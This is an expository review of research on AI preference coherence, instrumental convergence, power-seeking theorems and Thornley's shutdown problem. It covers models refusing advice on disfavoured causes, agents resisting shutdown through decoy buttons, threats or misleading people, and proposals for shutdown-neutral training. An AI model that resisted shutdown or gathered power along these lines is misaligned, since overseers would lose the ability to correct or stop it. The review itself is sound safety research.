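Slama and colleagues tested whether a model's stated preferences predict what it does in separate conversations. They asked five frontier models which recipient they preferred in every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 means an identical order.

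The models' donation advice closely matched their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" invite the same answer. Their refusals are stronger evidence of coherence. All five models refused to give advice more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

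Preferences had much less effect on the quality of work. In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the prompt said correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear pattern. Even for the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

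Training to be helpful may keep the models' preferences from affecting their work, in which case the preferences could still matter where that training is weaker. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings and little else. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also provides little evidence about deliberate pursuit of a goal, because Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

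Abels and colleagues also found a gap between models' answers and actions in games. They used the models' test answers to predict play in the final round. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would get for itself. Failure to plan ahead can't explain the gap, because no later moves could affect the choice in that round.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested motivation more directly. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

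Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions of the prompt, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

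| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome v. less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort v. no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer v. "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome v. no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Across 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, promising a model an outcome it preferred did not reliably improve its work in any, while appealing for effort did in 25. The promise of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than no promise. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays.

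The interval rules out an average effect anywhere near as large as the appeal's, but it is consistent with a win rate of 53%. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that fitted utilities aren't evidence of desires that motivate a model, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports this for the written work they tested but is weaker evidence about other kinds of action. They also left out the most capable models because of cost.

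### A sponsor's promise as a test of motivation

One worry is that a model loses nothing by working harder. An expected-utility maximiser that lost no utility through effort would do its best for any cause it considered better than nothing, so it would write equally well for its favourite and for any other such cause. The win rate for its favourite cause would be 50%, even though its preferences fully controlled its work.

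The appeal for effort makes that explanation unlikely. Both prompts in that comparison promised funding for healthcare at a children's hospital. A model that wanted the money for the hospital and had no reason to limit its effort would already have been doing its best, so the appeal should have added little. If models do have some reason to limit their effort, they should have worked harder for the cause they preferred. The explanation could still hold if the appeal changed what the models thought the user wanted. It made their essays longer and their vocabulary rarer, and the judges tended to favour both.

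The models also have to believe the promise. In comments on *Do LLMs have desires*, Ackerman's account of the experiment, one reader objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work, and that their reasoning showed belief much more often than suspicion.

The evidence from the models' reasoning is the stronger part of this reply. Training has taught models to avoid subjects like bioweapons, so a model could write a worse essay after reading about a sponsor's plan for them without believing that the sponsor exists. The worse essays show that the models noticed the plan, but not that they believed their essays would affect it.

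The results for harmful outcomes also complicate the conclusion that preferences don't motivate models. The models did worse work toward those outcomes, which they presumably would have ranked very low if asked. Ackerman reports something similar at the largest differences in utility, where models seemed to do worse work for policies they disliked. Preferences might therefore affect work only when a model strongly objects to the result. Alternatively, a trained reluctance to help with such things might cause both the low ranking and the poor work. An experiment could separate these explanations by using outcomes that a model ranks very low but that developers probably didn't train it to avoid.

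Nobody has run the same competition with people, so it isn't clear how large an effect to expect. A professional translator might do equally careful work for a favourite charity and for one they care little about.

Having models choose between tasks would avoid some of these problems. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) does this with pairs of real tasks, and criticises an earlier experiment for calling choices "revealed" when the model had no good reason to think it was making an actual choice. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence when they measured revealed preferences directly.

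A tester could give a model a limited budget, such as 100 web searches to divide between two grant applications, each for a different cause. Any search used on one application would be unavailable for the other, so even a model that wanted both to succeed would have to choose. The tester could swap the causes between the applications to check that the model was responding to the causes and not to the difficulty of the work. If the model still divided its searches without regard to the causes, its fitted utilities would be a poor guide to how it uses resources.

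## How much coherence instrumental convergence needs

The fourth step of the coherence argument is that expected-utility maximisers have reason to gather resources and keep themselves running. If this holds only for agents that satisfy every axiom, the inconsistencies in language models' answers are reassuring. If it also holds for much less coherent agents, a model could fail most of the tests described so far and still seek power.

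### From useful to sought

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. He argued that certain things, such as survival and resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Survival and resources would help an agent achieve most of the goals it might have.
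2. Seeking them would also serve most agents' goals as a whole, after allowing for costs, risks and conflicts between goals.
3. Agents do what best serves their goals as a whole.
4. So most agents will seek survival and resources.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the same objection about survival, which may help with one goal and hinder another, such as respecting what people want. Concluding that an agent will try to survive requires assumptions about all its goals, how much each one weighs and how the agent balances them.

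Those assumptions don't follow from coherence, since an agent that gives enough weight to people's wishes can satisfy every axiom and still let them switch it off. But completeness matters when goals conflict. Suppose an AI system wants to cure diseases and to respect people's wishes, and could speed up its research by taking computers that their owners want to keep. If it has no settled rate for trading one goal against the other, it may have a preferential gap between taking the computers and leaving them. We then can't use the third premise to predict what the system will do, because neither option serves its goals best.

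In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to the second premise that pursuing a useful means can require too great a sacrifice. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire wealth and technology with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that a sacrifice is something an agent doesn't want to make, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. If the agent only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources delays the milk. The reply is more convincing for goals that take years, where a month spent acquiring resources could save many months later.

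Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first premise requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as raising the probability of achieving it.

### What random desires favour

Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown, and gives every way the world could go an independent random score. The scores all have the same average and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. Sia maximises expected utility, so she satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

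For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Gallow still finds three biases that may leave some room for convergence.

With three or more acts, if the scores follow the same bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome varies as much as a single score. An act with two equally likely outcomes averages two scores, so its expected utility varies only 71% as much. The more variable act is more likely to have the highest expected utility, and also more likely to have the lowest. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

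Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her take the first. If she keeps them, she can take whichever prize she now prefers. This tendency holds even if she also cares whether her desires change. She then compares the score for changing her desires and taking the first prize with the higher of the two scores for keeping them and taking either prize. When all three scores are drawn at random from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. This doesn't mean that rationality requires her to, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that it doesn't.

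The third bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait, and a different prize will be offered on each of the next four days. Today's prize is the best of the five only 20% of the time, so she waits the other 80%. She can still be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, because four of the five begin with waiting.

A bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. She will probably play, because more of her possible plans begin that way. The example is artificial, since staying alive usually leaves an agent with more to choose from. But Gallow is right that whether an agent favours survival depends on its situation as well as on the agent. He concludes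 that the biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known formal results. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount rate. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

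Their measure of power is how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s onwards and R(s) is the reward for being there now. The first factor keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of ½, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two.

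The main theorems are about which actions are optimal when any reward function's rewards are reassigned to the states in every possible way. If the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. These models often represent shutdown as a single inescapable state, so far-sighted optimal policies tend to avoid it. Optimality is linked more loosely to power. In one of the environments studied, the action that led to more power was optimal for only a third of reward functions.

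An optimal policy requires complete and transitive preferences over courses of action, and it never selects a dominated course. The independence axiom matters only where chance affects the results. The theorems also assume that rewards attach to states, which excludes the utility functions over whole histories that can rationalise any behaviour.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player reaches an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a piece of fruit does in the other four, so an agent that maximises utility stays alive under most assignments.

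Many other decision procedures have the same tendency. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives two-thirds of the time. The tendency depends on whether the procedure is retargetable, which means that whenever its settings make it favour the smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of those settings makes it favour the larger set. If each setting that favours the smaller set has n such rearrangements, all leading to different results, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, and neither is the agent that always picks A, if the ghost is option A.

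This theorem assumes none of the conditions for coherence. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable, since developers want to direct systems to many different tasks. If they are right, incoherence alone is little reassurance. But the theorem counts possible settings and doesn't show which ones developers will choose.

The counting also works for preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because swapping two outcomes in the preferences swaps their utilities. So if three-quarters of the rearranged utility functions favour keeping options open, three-quarters of the rearranged preferences do too. Learning that an agent satisfies the axioms is therefore some evidence that it will keep its options open, if its preferences are over outcomes like those in the theorems. If its preferences could instead be over any history of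 observations and actions, satisfying the axioms is not evidence of this.

| Result | Completeness | Transitivity | Independence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow's random desires | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Follows |
| Turner and colleagues' optimal policies | Assumed | Assumed | Needed only where chance matters | Follows |
| Turner and Tadepalli's retargetable procedures | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
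| Counting preferences that satisfy the axioms | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Follows |

### One outcome against three

A small example shows what happens to the prediction when a condition fails. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome, W, and another lets the agent choose later between X, Y and Z.

| Agent | How often it takes the second action |
|---|---|
| Random strict ranking, no errors | 75% |
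| Random strict ranking, picks an action at random 20% of the time | 70% |
| Random preference in each pair, so cycles are possible | 62.5% |
| Gap between W and each of the others, picks evenly between actions | 50% |
| Gap between W and each of the others, picks evenly between outcomes | 75% |

Four outcomes have 24 strict rankings, and X, Y or Z is the best outcome in 18 of them, or 75%. The agent that makes errors follows its ranking 80% of the time and otherwise chooses between the two actions with equal probability, so its figure is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. This figure falls steadily as errors increase and reaches 50% only when every choice is random.

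Violations of transitivity weaken the prediction too. If a coin toss decides which outcome the agent prefers in each pair, each outcome has a ⅛ chance of beating the other three. W is best 12.5% of the time, one of the other three is best 37.5% of the time, and no outcome beats all the others in the remaining 50%. If the agent picks either action with equal probability when no outcome beats all the others, it takes the second action 37.5% + 25% = 62.5% of the time overall. A cycle among lower-ranked outcomes has no effect. If the agent prefers X to everything else, it takes the second action even if it also prefers W to Y, Y to Z and Z to W.

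A preferential gap can remove the tendency entirely. If the agent has no preference between W and any of the others, it has no reason to favor either action, and picking evenly gives each a 50% chance. A small bonus on X, Y and Z wouldn't change that. But gaps among X, Y and Z make no difference to an agent that prefers all three to W.

The last row of the table is an exception. An agent that settles a gap by picking evenly among the four outcomes takes the second action 75% of the time, just as Pac-Man usually survives if it picks an ending at random. So noise weakens the prediction gradually, while a gap around W removes it only if the agent's way of choosing doesn't favour the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem still holds for the agent that picks evenly between actions, but only trivially, because no setting makes that agent favour either action.

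This example doesn't require independence, since no outcome depends on chance. An agent that makes Allais's choices between gambles could still rank W, X, Y and Z and go to the best one. If the second action carried a 10% risk of ending with nothing, an agent that puts extra weight on certainty would take it less often.

The 75% also depends on counting W as one outcome. If W is a switched-off machine, one could instead describe it as nine trivially different outcomes. The first action could then lead to nine of the 12 outcomes, and 75% of random rankings would favour it. Thorstad makes this objection to Turner and colleagues by replacing a shutdown state with "Dreamland", an imagined large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One can reply that a sophisticated agent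 would value all those states similarly, but then the number of states is no longer much help in predicting what the agent will do.

Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if those values were rearranged. So the count is useful only for predicting what an agent will do when we don't know what it wants, and it predicts poorly if training makes some goals much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues themselves note that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

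### Caring about what happens later

In the example, the agent takes the second action to get something later, which an agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to do. The main environment in Turner and colleagues' paper shows how much this matters. The agent can shut down, go left or go right. Going left lets it stay in one state or alternate between that state and another, and going right lets it stay in either of two states. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, each action is best a third of the time for an agent with a discount rate of 0, which considers only the next state. For an agent that considers only its long-run average reward, going right is best 47% of the time, going left 29% and shutting down 24%.

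Most coherence tests on language models ask for one-off answers. A model could rank parrots, paintings and sums of money without any preference cycles and still never act for the sake of a later result. Even a model that contradicts itself in such rankings could steer reliably towards one distant result, which would give it a reason to protect the means of getting there. A comment on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* proposes asking whether an agent cares about what will happen in the future, instead of whether it resembles an expected-utility maximiser. The comment adds that instrumental convergence follows if the agent does care, unless concerns that aren't about the future override it. For instance, a strict rule against deceiving people could stop an agent from using deception to stay in operation.

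One test of consistency over time uses the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Without discounting, it says that the value of a state is

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′)],

where R(s,a) is the immediate payoff for taking action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The value of being somewhere is therefore the payoff from the best available action plus the expected value of where it leads.

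This rules out nothing if the tester can choose the payoffs freely. As *Coherence of Caches and Agents* explains, some set of short-term payoffs will fit any assignment of values to states. The values are constrained only if the payoffs come at the end, so that R is zero until then:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′).

Suppose a delivery robot's value for each place is its estimated chance of completing a delivery from there. From the lobby, the lift is equally likely to take it to the right floor, with a value of 0.9, or to the basement, with a value of 0.3. The stairs lead to a landing with a value of 0.5. The lift averages 0.6 and is the better option, so the lobby's value should also be 0.6. If the robot's stored value for the lobby is 0.7, its values are inconsistent by 0.1. A reward of 0.1 for using the lift would hide this error, so the check excludes such rewards.

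Testers can also apply the check to a robot that stores no values, by asking whether any values would fit its behaviour. Suppose it always leaves the lobby for the corridor and the corridor for the lobby, even though it could stay in either. Each place would have to be worth more than the other, so no values fit, which violates acyclicity. The tester has to rule out total indifference, which would fit any behaviour. Going to different places from different starting points isn't a violation in itself, since the robot may have several almost equally good ways to finish. When chance affects where an action leads, the check also relies on independence.

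### Measuring coherence in trained policies

The Bellman check asks whether a policy could be optimal for some distant goal. AI safety researchers have also built a graded measure, which asks how much a policy resembles the ones that pursuing a goal would produce. It compares two ways of generating policies: choosing a random reward function and finding an optimal policy for it, or choosing an action at random for each state. The coherence of a policy π is

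C(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions).

This is hard to calculate directly, even in a tiny environment. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million (4¹⁰) policies that always take the same action in a given state, and each is optimal for very few reward functions. The researchers therefore generated equal numbers of policies in the two ways and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's estimated coherence is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A policy equally likely to have come from either source scores 1.

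They tried this on 10,000 random environments of that size, with a discount rate of 0.9 and rewards on only some of the moves. The most informative feature was how many states a policy chose to stay in. The number of moves available along its route came next, followed by how long it took to settle into a loop. Combining the features improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a neural network did little better than a simple statistical model. Policies that kept options open and traveled to distant rewards tended to look coherent. This fits Turner and colleagues' theorems, but the setup partly ensured that it would, since the coherent examples were optimal policies in environments much like those the theorems describe.

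A second experiment used Taxi, a simple game in which a program picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The researchers trained 100 policies for 1,000 rounds each, 50 with random rewards only on final states and 50 with random rewards on every move. They treated the first group as more coherent, because those policies had to work towards an end. With suitable settings and enough attempts, classifiers learned to tell the groups apart.

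The researchers then tested the classifiers on three other kinds of policy. Some were trained for 20,000 rounds on the game's normal rewards, and others planned ahead by searching through possible moves. The third kind were good policies with 70 to 80 actions changed, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. As the researchers expected, the classifiers rated the looping policies as less coherent.

A further test casts doubt on the measure. As a program trained on the normal game, its coherence rating rose for roughly the first 10,000 rounds and then fell. The researchers say the classifier had learned from policies with much less training and didn't generalise to policies trained for longer. A falling score could therefore mean that a policy has become less coherent or just that it no longer resembles the examples the classifier learned from. The method also failed on CartPole, a pole-balancing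 game, because the program almost never returns to exactly the same state.

These measurements can't detect preferential gaps, the kind of incoherence that matters most in the branching example. The policies always take the same action in a given state, so an agent with a gap between two options would appear to prefer the one it takes. A tester could look for the gap by running a sweetening test at the fork, but only with a policy that can choose at random.

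## How much coherence shutdown resistance needs

The power-seeking theorems concern how many possible goals would lead an agent to stay switched on. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley instead starts from one agent's preferences and works out what it would do about its own shutdown button. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

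### From a preference to an action

Suppose that if an agent leaves its button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. The agent can also try to prevent this, which lowers the chance to 10%, or try to bring it about, which raises the chance to 90%. These actions cost nothing and change nothing else. According to Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably choose prevention, and an agent that prefers the opposite will reliably try to get someone to press it. The theorem has six conditions:

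- *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes that into account now.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* If two courses of events differ only in whether the agent tampered with the button, the agent is indifferent between them.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* Moving probability between two equally good outcomes leaves a gamble exactly as good as before.
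- *Transitivity.*
- *Better Chances.* For any X and Y and any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1−p)Y to qX + (1−q)Y.

Let U be what the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P what it expects if someone presses it. By Backward Induction, the agent treats leaving the button alone as the gamble 0.5U + 0.5P and preventing the press as 0.9U + 0.1P. After prevention, U and P also include the tampering, but the two indifference conditions and transitivity let us ignore this difference. If the agent prefers U to P, Better Chances implies that it prefers prevention.

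The proof doesn't require complete preferences, so it also works for agents with preferential gaps in comparisons the conditions don't cover. It doesn't require full independence either, though the condition about shifting probability comes close. If an agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences satisfied that condition for every gamble, it would also satisfy full independence, so an agent that makes Allais's choices will usually violate the condition somewhere. But the proof uses the condition only to swap outcomes that differ in whether the agent tampered with the button, and an agent that makes Allais's choices can still ignore that difference.

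Transitivity and Better Chances likewise matter only for the few gambles the agent faces at the button. A language model could have cyclic preferences about paintings, preferential gaps between careers and inconsistent attitudes to risk, and the argument would still hold if the model strictly preferred to keep running in the case at hand. One strict preference about shutdown may therefore be enough for the argument to hold, even if the agent's other preferences are incoherent.

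Thornley assumes that agents never choose an option when they prefer another available one. Random error in agents' choices weakens the prediction but doesn't eliminate it. In the logit model, an agent that chooses U over P 98% of the time would choose prevention over leaving the button alone 83% of the time, because prevention raises the chance of U by only 40 percentage points.

### Why neutrality is a knife edge

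An agent with no preference about the button has no such reason to tamper with it. The Second Theorem shows how rare this lack of preference is when preferences are complete. Given Option Set Independence, transitivity and completeness, an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y prefers any improvement of either one to the other. A sweetening test checks for this behaviour in an indifferent agent.

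Thornley's example is an agent that can run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts, which gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs have the same length. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the earlier or the later shutdown. If the number of facts could range from 0 to 100, at most 1% of pairs could be ties. Making finer distinctions therefore makes an agent more useful but less often neutral about shutdown.

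An agent with complete preferences is therefore neutral about shutdown only when its options are exactly balanced. Suppose designers make the agent indifferent between shutting down today after finding three facts and shutting down tomorrow after finding five. It will then prefer to keep running if it learns that it could find six tomorrow, and prefer to shut down today if it learns that it could find only four.

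Stuart Armstrong has proposed continually rebalancing the agent's utilities so that it always stays indifferent. This violates Option Set Independence. Thornley objects that such an agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down. It therefore has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working, and it will make long-term investments even when it is likely to shut down before they produce a return.

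### What an agent will pay

Tampering usually takes time and energy, so an agent might prefer to stay on and still decide that resisting isn't worth the cost. The Third Theorem addresses this by assuming patience. Write ⟨20, 30⟩ for discovering 20 facts today and 30 tomorrow, and suppose that

⟨10, 50⟩ ≻ ⟨20, 30⟩ ≻ ⟨30, 10⟩.

The agent will thus give up ten facts today for twenty tomorrow, so it prefers ⟨10, 50⟩ to ⟨20, 30⟩ and ⟨20, 30⟩ to ⟨30, 10⟩. In ⟨20, shutdown⟩, the agent finds 20 facts today and shuts down before finding any tomorrow. If it likes ⟨20, 30⟩ at least as much as ⟨20, shutdown⟩, then by transitivity it prefers ⟨10, 50⟩ to ⟨20, shutdown⟩, so it would give up ten facts today to avoid shutdown. If it likes ⟨20, shutdown⟩ at least as much as ⟨20, 30⟩, then it prefers ⟨20, shutdown⟩ to ⟨30, 10⟩, so it would give up ten facts today to bring shutdown about. Completeness guarantees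 that at least one of these two cases holds. If the agent had a preferential gap between ⟨20, 30⟩ and ⟨20, shutdown⟩, neither conclusion would follow.

More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that is indifferent between a final day without discoveries and no final day. It would give up all 50 facts today to prevent shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow.

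Thornley also concludes that an agent trained to dislike tampering might still tamper. An agent that has learned not to block access to its shutdown button might build a decoy button, make threats or mislead people about whether to press the real one. A patient agent may be willing to do something it dislikes, or to give up a lot to find methods that its training didn't cover.

The table lists the conditions of all three theorems, and the last column describes what could happen if a condition failed. When a condition fails, the theorem no longer applies, but the agent might still resist shutdown for another reason.

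| Condition | Theorem | Behavioural test | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | First, Second, Third | Offer early and late shutdown with and without a third option | The preference about shutdown may change with the other options |
| Transitivity | First, Second, Third | Use sets of three options that include shutdown | A preference for staying on may not carry over to the actions that make it likelier |
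| Backward Induction | First | Change what the agent can do next and see whether its choice now changes | The agent may not anticipate shutdown, but it can't plan even one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | Offer the same result with and without tampering, then add a small bonus to either | An agent that dislikes tampering may leave the button alone unless the stakes are high |
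| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | Move probability between two outcomes that the agent finds equally good | Tampering may affect the agent's view of a gamble even if it doesn't matter in a single outcome |
| Better Chances | First | Offer a 90% chance and a 50% chance of the outcome it prefers | The agent may prefer to stay on but do nothing to make that likelier |
| Completeness | Second, Third | Run a sweetening test between early and late shutdown | The agent can be neutral about shutdown over a wide range of options |
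| Pareto Indifference: only results at each step and the time of shutdown matter | Third | Offer two courses that match in both respects but differ in others | The results at each step no longer predict what the agent will pay |
| Patience | Third | Offer less now in return for more later | The agent won't pay now to affect a later shutdown, but it is little use for long tasks |

### Gaps that no improvement closes

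Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between any two that end at different times. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would choose at random between a short run with five facts and a long run with five, fifty or five thousand. It would lack a preference in all 36 pairs instead of at most six. This does not depend on a fine balance between the two runs, because the agent lacks a preference between any two runs of different lengths, however much either is improved.

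Thornley addresses the concern that an agent that chooses at random would be likely to resist shutdown at random. He argues that real actions only change the probabilities of different shutdown times. For example, early shutdown might have a 1% chance if the agent resists and a 99% chance if it doesn't, but early and late shutdown are both possible either way. Such options count as "same-length", so the agent can prefer one to the other instead of choosing at random.

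That preference favours allowing shutdown only if the agent also satisfies a condition Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to make one more likely. An agent with no preference between shutdown times should likewise refuse to give up anything of value to change their probabilities, a condition called Neutrality.

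The proof first extends POST from definite courses of action to gambles, which requires three more assumptions: Negative Dominance, acyclicity, and Non-Arbitrariness. Under Non-Arbitrariness, an agent that has any preferences between gambles whose possible lengths only partly overlap must have them in the clearest cases. Thornley then shows that such preferences would form a cycle.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip:

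| Action | Total if it shuts down early | Total if it shuts down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each of the two possible shutdown times, finds that allowing it is better in both cases, and so allows it. Its goal is just as bad as the maximiser's, but it doesn't give up paperclips to protect its future.

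This works only when resisting uses up resources and has no offsetting benefit for any given shutdown time. Thornley thinks nearly all situations meet this condition, because resources spent on resistance can't go directly towards the agent's goal. One exception is when the agent happens to build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button, and a second, independent shutdown mechanism would help there. Another is when resisting and surviving would be evidence that the agent is powerful. The agent might then expect to make ten paperclips instead of two if it is shut down late, and Neutrality would no longer settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would put little effort into resisting.

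### How a neutral agent can still be useful

Neutrality often leaves choices open. Suppose an agent could earn its user $1 today or invest the money and earn $3 tomorrow. Earning now is better if it shuts down tonight, and investing is better if it doesn't. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, which tells the agent to choose X over Y whenever

Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ),

where Xₗ is what option X yields if the run has length l, uₗ is the expected utility of that result, and both options allow the same finite set of lengths. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the option it chose. Leaving out those probabilities removes the reason to change them. In the example, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do will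 affect when they die.

Deriving Neutrality+ requires Neutrality, transitivity, a weak form of independence, and all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms among options of the same length. The trainer must also set how much a dollar in a short run is worth relative to a dollar in a long one, by making the agent indifferent between certain pairs of gambles. An agent may need only one strict preference to resist shutdown, but to be reliably neutral and useful it needs coherent preferences over many options and must lack preferences in exactly the right places.

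### Training agents to be neutral

In a fully observable environment, an agent can always maximise its expected reward without randomising, so ordinary training gives it little reason to choose at random. Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) changes this by reducing the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths.

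Suppose a run can have one of two lengths, the agent does equally well at either, and each earlier run of the same length cuts the reward by 10%. If the first run earns one point, ten runs of one length would earn 6.5 points in total, and five of each would earn 8.2. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs does best by choosing each length with probability one half.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents this way in gridworlds, small grids that a program moves around in. The agents learned to be useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and language models. In their gridworlds, as Thorstad describes them, an agent moves up, down, left or right, collects coins and can step on a button that postpones shutdown.

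Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, calculated for each length and averaged by how often it chooses that length:

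Usefulness = Σ P(l) · E(coins given l) / (most coins expected in l steps).

An agent that chooses each length half the time, collecting every coin in short runs and three-quarters of them in long ones, scores 0.875.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that DReST agents were more useful on the test set than ordinary agents, by 11% with one standard training algorithm (PPO) and 17% with another (A2C). The usefulness measure gives no credit for choosing a length with more coins to collect, so the DReST agents did not necessarily collect more coins overall.

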